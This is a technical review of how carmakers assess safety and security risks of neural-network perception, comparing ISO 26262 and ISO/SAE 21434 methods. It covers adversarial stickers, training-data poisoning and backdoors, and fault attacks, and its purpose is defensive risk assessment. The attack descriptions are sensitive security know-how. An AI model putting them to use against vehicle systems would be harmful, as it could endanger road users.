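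The security assessment relies on a safety mechanism designed for a different problem. A joint analysis could catch this, because the engineers who know what triggers the fallback would also review the attack. The EU document is only advisory, and its likelihood ratings cover connected vehicles in general, so a carmaker still has to rate the attack for its own system.

### The joint workflow

Earlier methods already combined the two analyses. THARA considers threats and hazards together, and STPA-Sec starts from losses that either an accident or an attack could cause. Pavlitska and colleagues apply the idea specifically to the weaknesses of neural networks, assuming a vehicle at SAE Level 3 or higher with separate perception, planning and control.

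1. Both analyses define the same item, a camera-based perception module. It takes in images and sends planning a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene.
2. For the HARA, engineers ask how each weakness could make the module malfunction. For the TARA, they list its assets and what each one needs protection from.
3. They write hazards for the HARA and threat scenarios for the TARA.
4. They rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and each threat by impact and feasibility.
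5. They turn the first set of ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and the second into a risk level.
6. They set safety goals from the HARA and decide how to treat the risks from the TARA.

The workflow covers five weaknesses. The last column shows the highest risk level that each received in the TARA.

| Weakness | Hazard in the HARA | Threat in the TARA | Risk |
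|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: the network fails on data unlike its training data | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency: the network needs a lot of computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow perception down | Medium |
| Explainability: people cannot trace the network's decisions | Engineers overlook a way in which the network fails | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
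| Plausibility: the network accepts physically impossible results | The car manoeuvres to avoid a false obstacle | An unrealistic object misleads planning | Medium |
| Robustness: small changes to the input cause errors | The car misclassifies or misses an object | An attacker uses a crafted object, a sticker or poisoned images | High |

Analyzing safety and security together can prevent a change that helps one from harming the other. Developers often make a network faster by pruning it, or removing connections that contribute little. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this typically makes the network less accurate or less robust. A safety team that prunes a network so the car can brake in time might therefore make the network easier to fool, and a separate security team might not find out.

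The shared item definition also has gaps. Pavlitska and colleagues identified six assets but set aside three, including the training and update pipeline, as not directly affected by the network's weaknesses. They still included poisoned images as a threat to the network's behaviour. An analyst who starts from the remaining assets could easily miss the labelling company in the umbrella attack. The workflow also recommends sensor fusion as a defence, but the item contains only camera perception, so the analyst would have to add the other sensors to judge that defence.

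Pavlitska and colleagues chose HARA and TARA because the main automotive standards require them and set out their steps explicitly. But HARA follows ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. A classifier that has always misread certain signs is not malfunctioning in this sense. A complete joint analysis for perception would also need the steps in ISO 21448 for identifying such hazards and the conditions that trigger them.

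### Lack of robustness in both analyses

In the HARA, the hazard is that crafted input leads to a crash or a missed object. Pavlitska and colleagues give it the worst controllability rating, C3, because no driver is available as a fallback at Level 4 and above. The resulting safety goal is for the perception model to withstand adversarial manipulation of its input or surroundings.

The ASIL also depends on severity, from S1 to S3, and on exposure, from E1 to E4. The table in ISO 26262 gives the same results as adding the three digits:

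$$S+E+C=7,\,8,\,9,\,10 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ASIL A, B, C, D}$$

Sums below 7 require only ordinary quality management. Suppose a driverless car might miss a stop sign and kill a pedestrian, which gives a severity of S3 and a controllability of C3. If exposure means how often the car drives through junctions with stop signs, it is E4 in a city, and the sum of 10 gives ASIL D. If exposure instead means how often those signs have adversarial stickers on them, it might be E1, and the sum of 7 gives ASIL A.

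The first reading is correct, because exposure describes the driving situation, not the cause of the failure. The missed stop sign therefore gets ASIL D whether fog, a software fault or a sticker caused it. This supports sharing the analysis of harm, but it also means that a separate HARA row for adversarial input adds little, since missing the same sign because of poor generalisation would be just as dangerous.

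The cause matters in the TARA, where Pavlitska and colleagues list three threat scenarios for lack of robustness.

| Threat scenario | Asset | Feasibility and reason | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene | Sensor data | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images in the training data | Network behaviour | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
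| A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | Perception outputs | Medium: physical proximity | High | Adversarial training, physical robustness |

Both analyses show a need for a more robust network, but the workflow has no rule for combining their results. If the HARA rated a hazard at a high ASIL and the TARA rated the matching threat as low risk, the engineers would have to decide which result should determine the amount of work.

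### Labels in place of scores

Each feasibility rating in the workflow consists of a label and a few words of explanation. This keeps the table short, but another analyst cannot check the rating because the assumptions about the attacker are missing. The next table uses the standard's attack-potential scale to score the sticker on the vehicle under three possible sets of assumptions.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
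|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman prints a published pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Expert develops a pattern on a public detector within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Expert also needs confidential details of the carmaker's model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |

All three attackers have to get near the vehicle, so the reason "physical proximity" applies to each, but the feasibility of their attacks ranges from low to high. The label "medium" is right only for the second attacker.

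Poisoning raises the same problem. Injecting images is easy if the carmaker collects its training data from public websites. If a proficient attacker needs up to a month, public knowledge and standard equipment, and has unlimited opportunity, the sum is 7, which means high feasibility. If the attacker has to know confidential details of a private dataset and has only moderate opportunity to alter it, the sum rises to 18 and the feasibility falls to medium.

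The three-level risk scale also hides differences. The poisoned images and the sticker are both rated high risk, although their feasibility differs. The formula from Ghosh's standard TARA would give them risk values of 5 and 4 for a severe impact.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts. Short labels are adequate for their purpose, which was to find the weaknesses that most need further study. A carmaker that has to justify a risk to an approval authority needs the scores behind the labels, and would also need them to set a targeted attack feasibility.

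### Rare events and deliberate attacks

For poor generalisation, the TARA rates feasibility as medium because the input is rare. Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents, but it is a poor guide to the feasibility of an attack, because an attacker can deliberately choose an object that the network has hardly ever seen, and putting it on the road may take no effort.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let $n$ be the number of times a day that a fleet's cars pass ordinary stop signs, and $p$ the share of these signs that they miss because of dirt, damage or weather. Let $m$ be the number of times they pass a sign that someone has attacked, and $q$ the share they miss there. The expected number of missed signs per day is

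$$N = n\,p + m\,q$$

Suppose 100,000 cars each pass 10 ordinary stop signs a day and miss one in a million. That gives $n\,p = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 1$ missed sign a day across the whole fleet. If 100 of the cars also pass one attacked sign each day and miss it 85% of the time, that adds $m\,q = 100 \times 0.85 = 85$ misses a day, all at the same junction. These numbers are invented, but they show how one attacked sign could cause more misses than all the ordinary signs combined.

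Engineers can estimate $p$ from enough test driving, and they can estimate $q$ by testing attacks on the car. Neither kind of test predicts $m$, which depends on whether someone decides to attack and which junction they choose. The analyst can use one severity rating for both causes but therefore needs a separate likelihood for each. The joint workflow allows this because it keeps two tables, but it is a mistake to carry a reason such as "rare input" from one table to the other.

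### Shared causes and shared remedies

Supporters of a joint analysis can accept that accidental failures and attacks have different likelihoods and still argue for common remedies. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the same sensitivity to small changes in the input causes accidental failures and makes adversarial attacks possible. Reducing this sensitivity could address both. Comparing the camera's result with a map would also reveal a missing stop sign, whether snow or a sticker has hidden it.

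Attacks are hard to prove, which strengthens the case for a joint analysis. If a car fails to stop at a stop sign with a strange mark on it, investigators may never learn whether someone designed the mark to mislead cars. A carmaker that waited for proof of intent before deciding whether its safety or security team should respond could leave the weakness in place for months.

But a remedy for accidents does not automatically work against attacks. Breier and Hou give the example of safety-critical chips that run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, so that a random fault in one core shows up as a difference. Researchers have shown that such chips can still be vulnerable to deliberately injected faults, even when certified to ASIL D, the most demanding safety level.

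Perception has the same problem. Training a detector on foggy images may help it in fog without helping it against a pattern optimised to fool it. Conversely, monitoring a dataset for tampering can stop poisoning, but it does not help a car detect a sign in low sun.

The carmaker therefore has to test a shared remedy separately against each cause. If a new version of a stop-sign detector passes the bad-weather tests but fails the tests with adaptive attackers, the carmaker can count it as a remedy for natural failures but should leave the feasibility rating for the sticker attack unchanged.

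## The case for measuring risk instead of judging it

Supporters of measurement want to replace expert labels, such as those Pavlitska and colleagues assigned, with test results. The tests could measure how much accuracy a model loses, how long an attack takes and how often anyone notices it. A carmaker could then repeat the tests on each new version of its model to see whether the risk had fallen.

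Researchers proposed several ways to measure risk instead of judging it in 2023 and 2024, and others have since built on their ideas. None of the methods gives a complete risk value, because nobody has measured how often people attack perception systems.

### Damage and effort in the Risk Measurement Framework

*RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) presents a Risk Measurement Framework for machine-learning models. It follows ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring the performance of information security. In the framework, a program attacks a neural network, then calculates one value for the damage and several for the attacker's effort.

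The damage value combines four measures of a classifier's performance. Accuracy $a$ is the share of images that it labels correctly. Precision $p$ is the share of its "stop sign" labels that are right, recall $r$ is the share of real stop signs that it finds, and the F1 score $F_1$ combines precision and recall. (The framework averages precision and recall over all types of sign.) Each measure lies between 0 and 1, so the damage is

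$$D=(1-a)+(1-p)+(1-r)+(1-F_1)$$

The program records attack time, computing resources and the number of steps as measures of effort. A step is a sub-goal, such as choosing a trigger or training a substitute classifier.

Schröder and Breier tried this on a small, undefended classifier for German road signs. They used a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card and planted a backdoor by poisoning half the training images.

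| Measure | Before the attack | Under attack | Added to the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes. It used 9% of the processor's capacity and 8,138 MB of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier rated the risk critical, the highest of three levels, because the attacker could do great damage with little effort.

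The reported damage value is 4.62, but the last column of the table adds up to 3.89, and the formula cannot give a value above 4. The attack clearly ruins the classifier either way. The four measures also overlap so much that adding them counts nearly the same failure four times.

Schröder and Breier did not combine the effort values because seconds, megabytes and steps have no common unit. Adding them would mean deciding how many seconds equal one step. The attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 relies on this kind of decision when it gives 4 points both to a month of work and to specialised equipment. Schröder and Breier also had no comparable measurements of other attacks, so they could not say whether 21 steps is a lot. Their "critical" rating therefore still depends on a judgement that the effort was low.

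The measured effort also covers only the 17 minutes spent training and running the network once the attacker has the data. To poison a carmaker's model, an attacker would first have to get into the labelling company or another supplier and then alter half the images without anyone noticing, which may be the hardest part. On the standard's scale, 17 minutes scores 0 for elapsed time, which would make the attack look much easier than it is.

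### Success and detection

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, start from the idea that an attack causes damage only if it fools the model and nobody notices in time to stop it. They split the probability of damage into two parts:

$$P_{\text{damage}}=P(\text{success})\times P(\text{undetected}\mid\text{success})$$

The second part is the probability that a successful attack goes undetected. Suppose a bold patch fools a detector in 90% of trials, but a monitoring system catches 80% of the successful attacks. The probability of damage is $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. A fainter pattern succeeds in only half the trials but escapes detection in 80% of those successes, so its probability of damage is $0.5\times0.8=0.40$, more than twice as high.

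To estimate this probability for a model, Klemenc and Trittenbach run several attacks on each test image and keep the smallest change that fools the model. They then use

$$\hat P_{\text{damage}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(d_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $d_i$ is the size of the smallest successful change to image $i$, and $u(d_i)$ is the probability that a change of that size goes undetected. An image on which every attack fails counts as 0. For example, if four of five images have values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and the attacks fail on the fifth, the estimate is $2.6/5=0.52$. This equals the success rate of 0.8 multiplied by the average chance of escaping detection, 0.65.

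Most benchmarks instead set a limit on how much an attack may change an image and count the attacks that succeed within it. Klemenc and Trittenbach compared the two approaches on four classifiers, using 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Each limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Classifier | Success rate, limit of 2 | Success rate, limit of 8 | Estimated probability of damage |
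|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without special training | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit at the lower limit and less safe at the higher one. The estimate avoids this contradiction because it covers every size of change.

However, Klemenc and Trittenbach had no people or monitoring software to detect the attacks. They assumed that a change is likely to go undetected if it is too small to fool most of the four classifiers. The results can therefore rank these classifiers, but 0.33 is not the probability of real damage. Adding a fifth classifier could change all the values.

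The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether an attack will be detected on the road. People could easily see Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on a stop sign, but might have taken them for graffiti. A carmaker would need to test whether people or its own software recognise such a sign as a danger, and only the software test would help passengers in a driverless car.

### Adding detection to the risk formula

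A 2026 method brings measured detection into the TARA itself. ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, extend the formula that Ghosh used for the risk value:

$$R=1+I\times F\times E,\qquad E=1-A_{\max}$$

Here $I$ is the impact, $F$ is the feasibility, and $A_{\max}$ is the highest alarm rate that any of the car's monitors reaches during the attack. If the monitors never raise an alarm, $E$ is 1 and the risk stays the same. If one of them raises an alarm throughout the attack, $E$ is 0 and the risk falls to 1.

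ud din and Ahmed simulated attacks that send false data to a lane-keeping system over the car's internal network. They compared seven monitors, including five that use machine learning. Five of the attacks had a severe impact and high feasibility, so they all received the maximum risk value under the standard's example matrix.

| Attack | Highest alarm rate | Standard risk | Risk with detection |
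|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy false data | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Value frozen at the start of the attack | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replay of earlier data | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Missing data | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

The carmaker can see from the new values, but not from the standard risk values, which attack its monitors miss. However, all five attacks pushed the simulated car out of its lane, including the one that set off an alarm the whole time. As with Ghosh's detectability factor, the lower risk value is justified only if the alarm comes in time. An average alarm rate does not show whether it does, since the first alarm could come immediately or after the car has left the lane.

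None of these attacks targets a perception model, but a carmaker could use the same formula for an attack that does. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign, and the attack has severe impact and high feasibility. Suppose also that in 90% of tests, the car detects the missing sign by comparison with its map in time to brake. Using 0.9 in place of $A_{\max}$ gives a risk of $1+2\times2\times0.1=1.4$.

### Which attacks people are likely to use

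An attack can work well and still be too expensive or conspicuous for anyone to bother with. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore tried to estimate how likely people are to use each kind of attack. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception, sorted the attacks into eight categories, and proposed seven metrics:

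- the attacker's knowledge of the system
- effectiveness, usually the attack success rate
- robustness to changes in weather, light and other conditions
- deployability, or how easily someone can carry out the attack
- stealthiness
- the attacker's cost
- the evaluation level, meaning whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle

They scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. High deployability or stealthiness scores 1, medium scores 2/3 and low scores 1/3. The scale is reversed for cost, so a low-cost attack scores 1. The risk score is the product of the three values.

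| Attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Adversarial patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
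| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

A printed photograph of a pedestrian ranks first because anyone with a printer can make one, and it can pass for a roadside advertisement. A laser attack ranks near the bottom despite its high success rate. Its equipment includes a function generator, an oscilloscope and a motorised mount that keeps the laser aimed at the car. This equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry, and would be visible to everyone on the street.

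The scores need regular updates. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared attack, published a year later, used equipment costing less than $50 and light that people cannot see. Its low cost and high stealthiness would give it a score of 0.33 even if deployability stayed low, nine times the score for its category.

Because Chakraborty and Chen left out effectiveness, the ranking does not show which attacks are most likely to cause harm. A printed pedestrian scores 1 even if the car's lidar would reveal that the figure is flat. In a TARA, the score could help an analyst rate feasibility, but the analyst would still need to find out whether the attack works on the car and how much damage it could do.

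### Exposure and severity across AI functions

Chakraborty and Chen covered only physical attacks on perception. Grosse and Alahi assessed AI functions from perception to control, and included backdoors, privacy breaches and copied models as well as adversarial examples. They introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity for these attacks. Their assessment gives carmakers a broader view of where AI could be vulnerable, but Pavlitska and colleagues point out that it is not a complete TARA.

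Grosse and Alahi contribute to the case for measurement mainly by describing what researchers have not yet tested. They call for more realistic security evaluations and a better balance of sensors, learning methods and assumptions about the attacker. They also call for more work on attacks during training, effective defences, and tests of complete systems.

Testing the perception model alone can greatly overstate the danger of an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection sometimes had no effect on the full driving system.

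A later survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also compares attacks by practical exposure and the capabilities the attacker needs. It groups them by whether they target a vision system's data, model or input. An analyst could use these groups to check that a set of tests covers more than stickers and patches.

### Published attacks as a biased sample

Critics can object that measurements taken from published papers reflect what researchers chose to study and managed to make work. Chakraborty and Chen cite a finding that more than 86% of reported attacks on autonomous vehicles targeted perception, and that about 60% of these were against cameras. Criminals might choose different targets.

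Research on cameras is uneven too. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. They assigned 29 to the physical scene or the camera's sensor and only five to the stage that prepares the raw image for the perception model. A low number of known attacks on that stage may just mean few people have looked for them.

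Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attacks. Suppose 20 teams try the same kind of attack. Four reach a 90% success rate and publish, while the other 16 reach 10% and do not. The published average is 90%, but the average across all 20 teams is $(4\times90+16\times10)/20=26\%$.

The bias toward publishing successful attacks matters less in a TARA than in a forecast of accidents. An attacker can copy the best published method and ignore the failures, and the easiest attack path usually sets the feasibility rating. Published successes can therefore show that a rating is too low, but not that it is too high, because a sample without failures contains no evidence that an attack is harder than analysts think.

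Kühr and colleagues also found that papers make different assumptions about the attacker, which affects both the impact and the feasibility of the attacks. They classified the attacks using ISO/SAE 21434 and offer a tool for repeating the analysis. A carmaker can avoid much of this problem by running a fixed set of attacks on its own model, giving each the same time and equipment, and recording failures as well as successes.

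### Numbers that still depend on judgement

Turning labels into numbers does not make them measurements. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), for example, rates threats on four dimensions from low to critical, converts the labels to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and adds them up. A total of 8 to 10 means medium severity. A threat with two critical and two low ratings scores $4+4+1+1=10$, the same as a threat with two high and two medium ratings, so both count as medium. Treating these two threats as equally serious is a judgment built into the scoring method.

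Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and that finding the real ones would need a user study. But anyone can test how much the choice matters. Let medium be $m$ and low be $l$, with $1>m>l>0$. A printed image scores 1, a patch scores $m$, camouflage scores $m^2$ and a 3D object scores $l$. The printed image and the patch always rank first and second, but the order of the next two depends on the values. With $m=0.5$ and $l=0.3$, camouflage scores 0.25 and the 3D object scores 0.30, which reverses their order.

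A carmaker can therefore rely more on the top two places than on the third, as long as it accepts the labels. It could replace some labels with measurements. Cost is the easiest to measure, because the analyst can add up the price of the equipment. For stealthiness, researchers could place harmless altered signs along a test route and ask drivers what they noticed.

Simulation can also replace some expert judgement. Breier and Hou cite work by Kamtam and colleagues, who used simulation to estimate the window of opportunity because the usual ratings did not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. A simulation still depends on assumptions about the attacker, but others can change those assumptions and run it again.

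### The missing base rate

The hardest number to obtain is the base rate, which is how often anyone attempts an attack. Tests can show that an adversarial patch works 90% of the time and that monitors miss it half the time, but these results apply only after someone has put up the patch.

The gap affects the mathematics of Chakraborty and Chen's score. They define it as the probability that someone uses attack $A$, given the metrics $R_1$ to $R_n$, and multiply the separate probabilities because they treat the metrics as independent. If the metrics are independent both in general and among the attacks that people use, probability theory gives

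$$P(A\mid R_1,\dots,R_n)=\frac{P(A\mid R_1)\times\cdots\times P(A\mid R_n)}{P(A)^{\,n-1}}$$

The formula leaves out the denominator, which contains the base rate $P(A)$. This would not change the ranking if the base rate were the same for every attack. But the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 1 for a printed image does not mean that someone is certain to use a printed image.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) calls for assessing which threats are likely before designing a security audit for AI components. It proposes four levels for how concrete the research on a threat is, from theory unrelated to any driving system to a vulnerability exploited in practice. The levels help an analyst separate speculation from experience, but most attacks on perception have not reached the top level.

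Even a record without any known attacks sets a rough upper limit on the rate. Suppose a fleet has driven for $n$ car-years without a recognised attack, and the carmaker would recognise a share $s$ of attacks. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per car-year, the chance of recognising none is $e^{-\lambda n s}$. This chance falls below 5% when

$$\lambda>\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

A million car-years of data, with every attack recognised, would be compatible with up to about 3 attacks a year on a fleet of a million cars. If the carmaker recognises only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 30. The limit also applies only if the future attack rate is similar to the past rate. A single group could invalidate it within days by sharing a ready-to-print pattern online.

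Carmakers could improve the estimate by looking for places where many cars make the same mistake. If dozens of cars miss one stop sign in clear weather but recognise the others nearby, someone should inspect it. The cause may be a faded sign or an overhanging branch rather than an attack. But without such checks, $s$ stays close to zero, and a clean record is very weak evidence that attacks are rare.

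## How feasible is a physical attack? Why the ratings disagree

A sticker on a camera lens is rated as highly feasible under the attack potential approach and very low under the attack vector approach. Ratings for attacks on a car's chips disagree in the same way, and Breier and Hou trace the problem to the example scales in ISO/SAE 21434. Two of the three approaches in the standard's Annex G rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, no matter how weak the design is. The third, attack potential, can give the same attack any of the four ratings, depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker.

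Breier and Hou studied side channels, fault injection and debug ports. They note that false sensor input needs its own interpretation of feasibility, so their method does not directly cover a stop sign altered with stickers. But an analyst rating that attack would use the same scales and have to answer the same questions about the attacker.

### The cap on physical attacks

The attack-vector approach rates the feasibility of every physical attack as "very low". The CVSS-based approach does too, even though it multiplies four weights, because a physical attack can score at most 0.91 and every score up to 1.05 is rated very low.

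A physical attack cannot score above the threshold of 1.05, whatever the car, because the weight for physical access is only 0.20. The weights for complexity, privileges and user interaction would need a product above $1.05/(8.22\times0.20)\approx0.64$, but their highest possible product is 0.556. The highest possible score is 2.52 for a local attack, 2.84 for an adjacent one and 3.89 for one over a network.

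In the standard's example matrix, very low feasibility gives a risk of 1 for a moderate or major impact and 2 for a severe one. An open debug port that exposes a key used by a whole fleet therefore gets the same risk value as a key inside a tested secure chip. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks of 3 or higher, so those companies would not fix the open port.

Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, object that these ratings suit enterprise IT better than cars. For example, an owner who wants more engine power has unlimited time with the engine's control unit. They propose adjusting the ratings for each attack vector using Twitter posts about vehicle tampering. In their trial, the full set of posts pointed to physical reprogramming of the control unit, while recent posts pointed to the diagnostic socket.

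This would not help with a stop sign. Oberti and colleagues adjust the ratings only for attacks the owner approves of, so a stranger's sticker would keep its very low rating. Posts also show how popular an attack is, which is different from how hard it is.

### One fault attack, four ratings

The attack-potential approach has no cap, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou show this with an electromagnetic fault attack, in which a pulse disturbs a chip while it checks whether software is genuine. The first person to attack a type of chip may need months to find the right position and timing for the pulse, but someone using the published method can finish within a week.

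| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with their own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with their own car or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower without permission to touch the car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

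The chip is the same in every row. For a major impact, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

The scale for elapsed time makes the problem worse. An attack that takes up to six months scores 17, which is 13 points more than one that takes up to a month. The medium and low bands together cover only 11 points, so this single judgement can move an attack from high directly to very low. Some attacks are less sensitive to the assumptions. For example, reading a chip through an open debug port has a total score between 3 and 13 under all of Breier and Hou's assumptions, so its feasibility is always high.

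The HEAVENS threat-level scale avoids the jump because it leaves out elapsed time. The fault attack scores 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment, whether the attacker is the first or a follower with a spare unit. The total of 3 means high feasibility for both.

In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) compared this scale with attack potential for all 256 combinations of the four factors other than elapsed time. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and differed by one level in the rest. To make the comparison, they had to calculate elapsed time from those four factors, so their result cannot show what happens when a published method makes an attack faster while everything else stays the same. They also expect the standard's three approaches to disagree, especially the one based only on distance.

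### Attacker profiles and competing paths

Breier and Hou's first remedy is to make the analyst state who the attacker is. They define five profiles, each with its own window of opportunity:

- The owner has unlimited access to the car and can buy spare parts.
- A workshop has the car for hours or days, which counts as a moderate window.
- An unauthorised third party has minutes or hours, which counts as difficult.
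- An analyst with a donor unit, bought from the parts market, has unlimited time in a laboratory.
- A remote attacker can run code on the car but never touches it, so the window depends on the network.

An owner who disables a truck's speed limiter endangers other people. Analysts easily overlook owners as possible attackers because the standard rates harm to road users, and owners seem unlikely to harm themselves.

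The next step is to compare the attack paths with each other. Let $C(P)$ be the damage scenarios that path $P$ can cause, and let $v_i(P)$ be its level on each of the five attack-potential factors. Path $P'$ dominates $P$ if

$$C(P')\supseteq C(P)\quad\text{and}\quad v_i(P')\le v_i(P)\ \text{for every factor } i$$

$P'$ can cause at least as much damage as $P$ and is no harder in any respect. Since the easiest path usually sets a threat's rating, $P$ cannot raise the risk as long as $P'$ exists. The comparison uses only the order of the levels, so two analysts can agree on it even if they disagree about how many points each level should get.

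Sometimes the carmaker can remove the easier path. If an open debug port exposes a key, the carmaker should close the port before testing whether an attacker could also extract the key by measuring power consumption. In other cases the easier path is part of the technology. Any unit on a CAN segment can keep the others from transmitting, so a fault attack that only makes one of those units restart adds nothing to what the same attacker could already do.

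### No credit without evidence

A very low rating implies that the hardware resists attack, even if nobody has checked. Breier and Hou therefore use a three-level gate to determine what evidence an analyst needs before relying on that resistance. H0 requires only a recorded argument. H1 requires a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party. H2 requires test results from production-like hardware that the analysts can review themselves.

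| Impact | Attack affects one vehicle | Attack extends to others or defeats a trust anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | H0 | H0 |
| Moderate | H0 | H1 |
| Major or severe | H1 | H2 |

A trust anchor is a decision that other protections depend on, such as whether the start-up software is genuine. A published attack on a similar component raises the level from H1 to H2. The level is H0 if no attacker in scope can carry out the attack path, or if an easier path that the carmaker cannot remove dominates it.

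Until there is evidence of resistance, the analyst gives no credit for it and rates the attack as if a follower were carrying it out. A description of the countermeasures does not count as evidence, because countermeasures can fail. Breier and Hou, for example, cite a parity check meant to detect a single flipped bit, but it was ineffective against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits at once.

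They tried the method on an invented but realistic gateway, the unit that passes messages between a car's networks. In one attack path, the attacker tries to extract message keys from a security chip. The sum is 27 and the risk is 2 if the supplier provides a suitable evaluation summary, but the sum is 8 and the risk is 5 without one.

The two capped approaches gave all seven physical paths in the example a risk of 1 or 2. The new method gave five of them a risk of 4 or 5, and these led to countermeasures or tests. The supplier's evidence settled the sixth, and the analysts excluded the seventh with a recorded reason. They also excluded an eighth path, which needed no physical access.

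### Ten published attacks

Breier and Hou then examined ten studies, published between 2008 and 2025, of attacks on automotive components or protocols. In all ten, the researchers had physical possession of the hardware, as an owner or an analyst with a donor unit would. In seven, they got in through a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four included an attack on the cryptographic calculations.

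In eight studies, the attack affected more than the targeted unit or defeated a trust anchor. One team used standard programming tools to read the software of a keyless-entry system and found master keys in it. With those keys, intercepting a single signal was enough to clone a car's remote control. A rating based on physical access would cover only the laboratory work, not the car thefts that could follow without physical access.

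If the impact of all ten attacks was at least major, the gate would have required test results for eight and an evaluation summary for two. The attack-vector and CVSS-based approaches would have rated all ten very low. This is good evidence that the cap hides real weaknesses. The sample does not show whether the gate requires too much testing, because it contains no hardware that withstood an attack. Breier and Hou acknowledge this, and add that they chose the studies deliberately, so the proportions do not show how common each type of attack is.

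### A sticker on a stop sign

The same method can be applied to an adversarial pattern on a stop sign. The illustrative scores below assume a severe impact, because a car that drives through the junction without stopping could kill someone, and an unlimited window of opportunity, because the sign stands beside a public road. The last column uses $R=1+I\times F$.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk |
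|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman prints a published pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High | 5 |
| Expert needs up to a month and confidential details of the model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Expert needs up to six months but only public knowledge | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | Low | 3 |
| Expert needs up to six months and confidential details | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Very low | 1 |

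Like the fault attack, the sticker can receive any of the four feasibility ratings. If the analyst instead rates it by attack vector and chooses "physical", even the layman's attack gets a very low feasibility rating. The risk is then 2 by the standard's example matrix and 1 by the formula. The risk value for an attack by a person with a printer and some tape can therefore be anywhere from the lowest on the scale to the highest, depending on how the analyst rates it.

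The expert's 30 points are a poor guide to the risk over the car's lifetime, because the expert has to do the work only once and a car may stay on the road for well over a decade. If someone posts the finished pattern online, the feasibility rises from very low to high that day, without any change to the car. Under Breier and Hou's rule, analysts rate the follower unless evidence shows that each new target needs the full effort again.

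Smart-card evaluators deal with this by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make that distinction, but a carmaker could record both sums for the stop-sign attack, 30 for developing it and 0 for repeating it. It would then know which rating becomes outdated if a working pattern appears.

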